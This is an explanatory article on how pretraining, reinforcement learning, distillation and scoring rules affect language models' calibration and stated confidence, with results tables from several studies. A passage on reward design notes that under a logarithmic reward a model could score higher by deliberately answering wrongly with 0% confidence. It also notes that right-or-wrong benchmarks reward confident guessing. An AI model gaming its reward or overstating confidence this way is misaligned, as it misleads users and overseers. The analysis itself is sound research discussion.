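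### Pretraining calibrates weak models too

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain how pretraining could produce calibration. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a 70% probability on many questions, but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce its average penalty by

0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023.

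Training adjusts a model to reduce the penalty, so it should make this change. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment to its confidence would reduce the penalty. They assume, without fully proving it, that pretraining finds every adjustment the model can easily learn. An adjustment should be easy to learn if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how often it would give each possible answer.

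More than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics tested the theory. Each experiment collected 50 answers per question from a model, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. Accuracy did not correlate with calibration error.

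The scoring rule therefore rewards calibration, but the result weakens the argument from capability. A small base model can have little skill and still give accurate probabilities, like a forecaster who always quotes the city's average chance of rain. Kadavath and colleagues may have found an effect of model size because their results depended on the question format. Calibration improved when the prompt included worked examples and got worse when they replaced one option with "none of the above". Smaller models may have struggled more with the format. Even in that study, models were not noticeably better calibrated on the tasks where they were more accurate.

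Greater capability can also make calibration worse. When base models wrote out their reasoning before answering maths questions, they became underconfident. On school maths problems, the most common of a model's 50 answers to each problem was almost always right, but its share of the 50 was often much lower than that success rate.

A calibrated model can still make false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) showed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that base models can be expected to make errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated base model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

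### How later training changes calibration

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of this post-training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. These rewards usually aren't proper scoring rules, so the argument from pretraining no longer applies.

Kadavath and colleagues found that models appeared very poorly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people are likely to prefer. Calibration plots from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but that its calibration worsened after reinforcement learning.

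Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and a version further trained to imitate example answers, both trained with the logarithmic score, were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which had also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated. This result covers only one family of models, but it fits the theory that the training objective affects calibration.

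The damage to calibration can be easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed it in their models by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how extreme a model's probabilities are, to 2.5. This raises the odds between any two options to the power of 1/2.5, so on a two-option question, 95% becomes about 76%. The model's top choice stays the same, so its accuracy doesn't change. The same temperature worked on three sets of questions, but the researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that this method could not correct.

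### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of AI models encourage confident guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

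Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9 points, which is positive only if *p* is above 90%.

Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and did not train models under both scoring systems to compare them. A model could guess on every question and still attach accurate probabilities to its guesses. Right-or-wrong scoring ignores those probabilities, so it gives the model no reason to make them accurate and no direct reason to exaggerate them.

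### Adding calibration to the reward

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested a reward that does depend on stated confidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model could not always find the answer.

The usual reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The new reward subtracted the Brier score of the model's stated confidence. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states *q*, the expected reward is

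*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

With the Brier score, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. This does not hold for every proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, and an honestly stated confidence of 50%, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0, so the model could score higher by always being wrong while remaining perfectly calibrated.

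| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The two rewards produced almost the same accuracy on HotpotQA but very different calibration. The results for the right-or-wrong reward match those of a model that always claims certainty. With that reward, calibration error on HotpotQA fell only because accuracy rose. Calibration got worse on the other tests, where accuracy barely changed.

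The base model's stated confidence was also poor. Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated, but they measured confidence by how often a model repeated an answer, while Damani and colleagues asked the model to write down a number. Pretraining can make the frequency of an answer match its accuracy without teaching the model to report that frequency. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty helped little, reducing its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

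### Learning from a teacher that has seen the answer

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied another common training method, on-policy distillation. In the version they tested, the student model answers a question unaided, and the teacher is the same model with extra information, such as a correct solution. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's, including those for the tokens that state confidence. A teacher that has seen the solution can justifiably state a confidence near 100%, but the student learns to state similar confidence without seeing the solution.

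The repair changes only the stated confidence in the training examples. The researchers have the student answer each question eight times and replace the stated confidence with the share of answers that were right. If six are right, the student learns to state 0.75. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on chemistry questions and on tasks that require choosing and using software tools.

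| Test and training | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry: original model | 31.0% | 0.897 | 0.587 |
| Chemistry: distillation | 49.1% | 0.972 | 0.486 |
| Chemistry: distillation with repair | 50.0% | 0.382 | 0.266 |
| Tool use: original model | 64.7% | 0.971 | 0.324 |
| Tool use: distillation | 67.6% | 0.996 | 0.321 |
| Tool use: distillation with repair | 70.6% | 0.699 | 0.228 |

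Distillation raised accuracy but left the model severely overconfident. On chemistry, accuracy rose by 18 points and confidence by about 8, so overconfidence fell from 59 points to 48. On tool use, overconfidence hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues' own figures therefore contradict their claim that distillation made overconfidence worse. Confidence did become a worse guide to which tool-use answers were right. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 9%, largely because almost every answer had the same confidence.

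The repair improved calibration without reducing accuracy, but some miscalibration remained. On tool use, mean confidence almost exactly matched accuracy because overconfidence on some tasks cancelled underconfidence on others, but the ECE was still 0.228. On chemistry, the repaired model was underconfident by 12 points. With a second distillation method, the repair reduced ECE on chemistry only from 0.157 to 0.141, while accuracy stayed at about 80%. The reported percentages suggest that the tool-use test had only 68 tasks, so a three-point difference in accuracy amounts to two tasks.

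Zhang and colleagues, who were promoting a competing method, also tested the Brier reward and got a less favourable result than Damani and colleagues had. On chemistry, the model trained with the Brier reward got 65.8% right, compared with 74.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Adding calibration to the reward may therefore reduce accuracy in practice, even though in theory it should not.

Increasing model size did not solve the problem, as mean confidence after ordinary distillation stayed close to 100% across versions of Qwen3 from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. After the repair, confidence rose with accuracy, but the smallest model was badly underconfident, with average stated confidence of about 30% and accuracy of about 58%.

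A highly capable model can be well calibrated. Zhang and colleagues gave the chemistry test to 12 leading models, and Claude Opus 4.6 was both the most accurate and the best calibrated. It got 83.8% of the questions right with a mean confidence of 0.838. Its ECE was only 0.027, so the match did not come from large errors cancelling out. The match to three digits is partly luck, since the test apparently had about 210 questions and chance could move the accuracy by five points either way. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident, getting 71.9% right with a mean confidence of 0.997. Anthropic has not disclosed how it trained Opus 4.6, so it is unclear whether the good calibration came from greater capability or from training aimed at calibration.

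### Confidence in an answer and confidence on a question

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so its confidence can refer to whether one particular answer is right or to how often it would answer the question correctly. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call calibration in the first sense "response calibration" and in the second sense "capability calibration".

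Suppose a model gets a certain question right in 70% of attempts. The ideal confidence on the question is 70%. The ideal confidence in a particular answer is 100% if that answer is right and 0% if it is wrong. Yang and colleagues proved that the two Brier scores are related by

capability score = average response score − variance of correctness.

Here the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model that states 70% every time gets a perfect capability score of 0 and an average response score of 0.21.

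The right measure depends on the decision. A doctor with one diagnosis from a model needs to know whether that diagnosis is right. A company choosing which model to use, or how many attempts to pay for, needs the success rate. If a model solves a problem in 30% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

Zhang and colleagues' fix trains the model to estimate how often it answers each question correctly. A model that learned this perfectly would state the same confidence in right and wrong answers to the same question, so the fix does not directly teach it to detect individual mistakes.

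Yang and colleagues estimated success rates from 100 answers per question. Researchers can't do this with people, who remember their earlier answers. Studies of human experts therefore usually compare one confidence rating with one answer, so they can't separate an expert's general ability on a question from luck on that attempt.

The experiments also suggest that models contain information about their own ability that their stated confidence does not convey. Yang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple statistical formula, to predict a model's success from its internal activity as it read the question. The table gives capability scores for Qwen3-8B, where lower is better.

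| Method | Trivia questions | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|
| Random confidence | 0.287 | 0.280 |
| Stated confidence | 0.246 | 0.409 |
| Stated confidence, corrected | 0.166 | 0.133 |
| Probe | 0.116 | 0.058 |

The correction used isotonic regression, which replaces stated confidence levels with values fitted to questions with known answers, without reversing their order. This method cannot separate questions to which the model gave the same confidence. The probe did better, so the stated confidence lacked some useful information. A model's self-knowledge may therefore develop with capability without appearing in the confidence it states to users.

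Another model, gpt-oss-20b, was already well calibrated in its stated confidence on a set of maths problems, and the correction made its score slightly worse, from 0.019 to 0.022.

### Where AI gets more feedback than people

Bridge players learn the results of many similar contracts within minutes, while chief financial officers wait a year for each stock market return. A language model can be in either position, depending on the question. Where answers are already known, it has a large advantage over people because it can be tested on far more questions. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster says 80% every time. Chance would move the observed success rate by only about 0.6 points over 20,000 independent questions, but by about 12 points over 44, the most forecasts that any CFO in the Duke survey made. Overlap between the CFO's forecasts would make the second figure larger.

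Developers can also use this evidence more reliably than the CFOs, who widened their ranges too little after a miss. A developer can apply a fitted correction to every future answer from a model. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that such corrections, or further training, could improve the calibration of accurate but poorly calibrated models without making them less accurate.

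A thousand copies of a model can forecast the economy of 2040, but nobody can check those forecasts until then, and there will be only one outcome to check them against. Rare events cause a similar problem. Telling a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk takes hundreds of resolved cases, because even in 300 cases a 1% risk would produce only about three events on average, and a 0.1% risk would usually produce none.

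Both the Brier reward and the distillation repair need someone to decide which answers are right, which is difficult for disputed questions. Zhang and colleagues tried replacing the automatic checker by comparing the student's answers with the answer the model gave after seeing a correct demonstration. This worked nearly as well, with an ECE of 0.271 on chemistry compared with 0.266 with the checker, but someone still had to supply the correct demonstration. If experts disagree about the answer, a model trained this way would learn how often it agrees with the person who wrote the demonstration, which may differ from how often it is right.

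### Calibration on new kinds of question

When the correct answer to a question won't be known soon enough, developers have to rely on calibration learned from other questions. Kadavath and colleagues tested how well this works by training models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. A model trained only on trivia was well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks, where it was mostly underconfident.

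The trivia-trained model's ranking of questions by difficulty transferred better than its probabilities did. Given one arithmetic problem it could usually solve and one it usually could not, the 52-billion-parameter model gave the first a higher probability 93% of the time. Training on arithmetic as well raised this only to 99% but reduced the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. On a story-completion task, the trivia-trained model gave low probabilities to almost everything, and its ranking was poor too.

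Training on more varied tasks improved calibration, but it could also turn underconfidence into overconfidence. After training on trivia alone, the model was mostly underconfident on school maths problems. Training on four kinds of task made it better calibrated on these problems but overconfident. The problems were new to the model in both cases.

Newer methods have similar limits. Training with the Brier reward gave an expected calibration error of 0.03 on the kind of question used in training and 0.21 on six other tests. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on new tasks is often still high.

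Zhang and colleagues found that repair on tool-use tasks improved calibration on chemistry much more than the reverse. After repair on tool use alone, Qwen3-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.358 on chemistry, down from 0.587 in the original model. After repair on chemistry alone, it was 95% confident but only 65% accurate on tool use, and its ECE there was 0.307, barely below the original 0.324. The same model had been underconfident on chemistry, so a user who corrected for that by raising its confidence on tool use would have made the error worse.

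The best correction may also differ between familiar and new questions. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, found that adjusting the temperature reduced calibration error on the kind of data used in training. Label smoothing, which trains a model to give even the correct answer a probability below 100%, helped on unfamiliar data.

An AI model's excellent calibration on one test may not carry over to another. Claude Opus 4.6 had an expected calibration error of 0.027 on the chemistry questions but 0.069 on the private questions in Confidence Bench. People's calibration also transferred unevenly.
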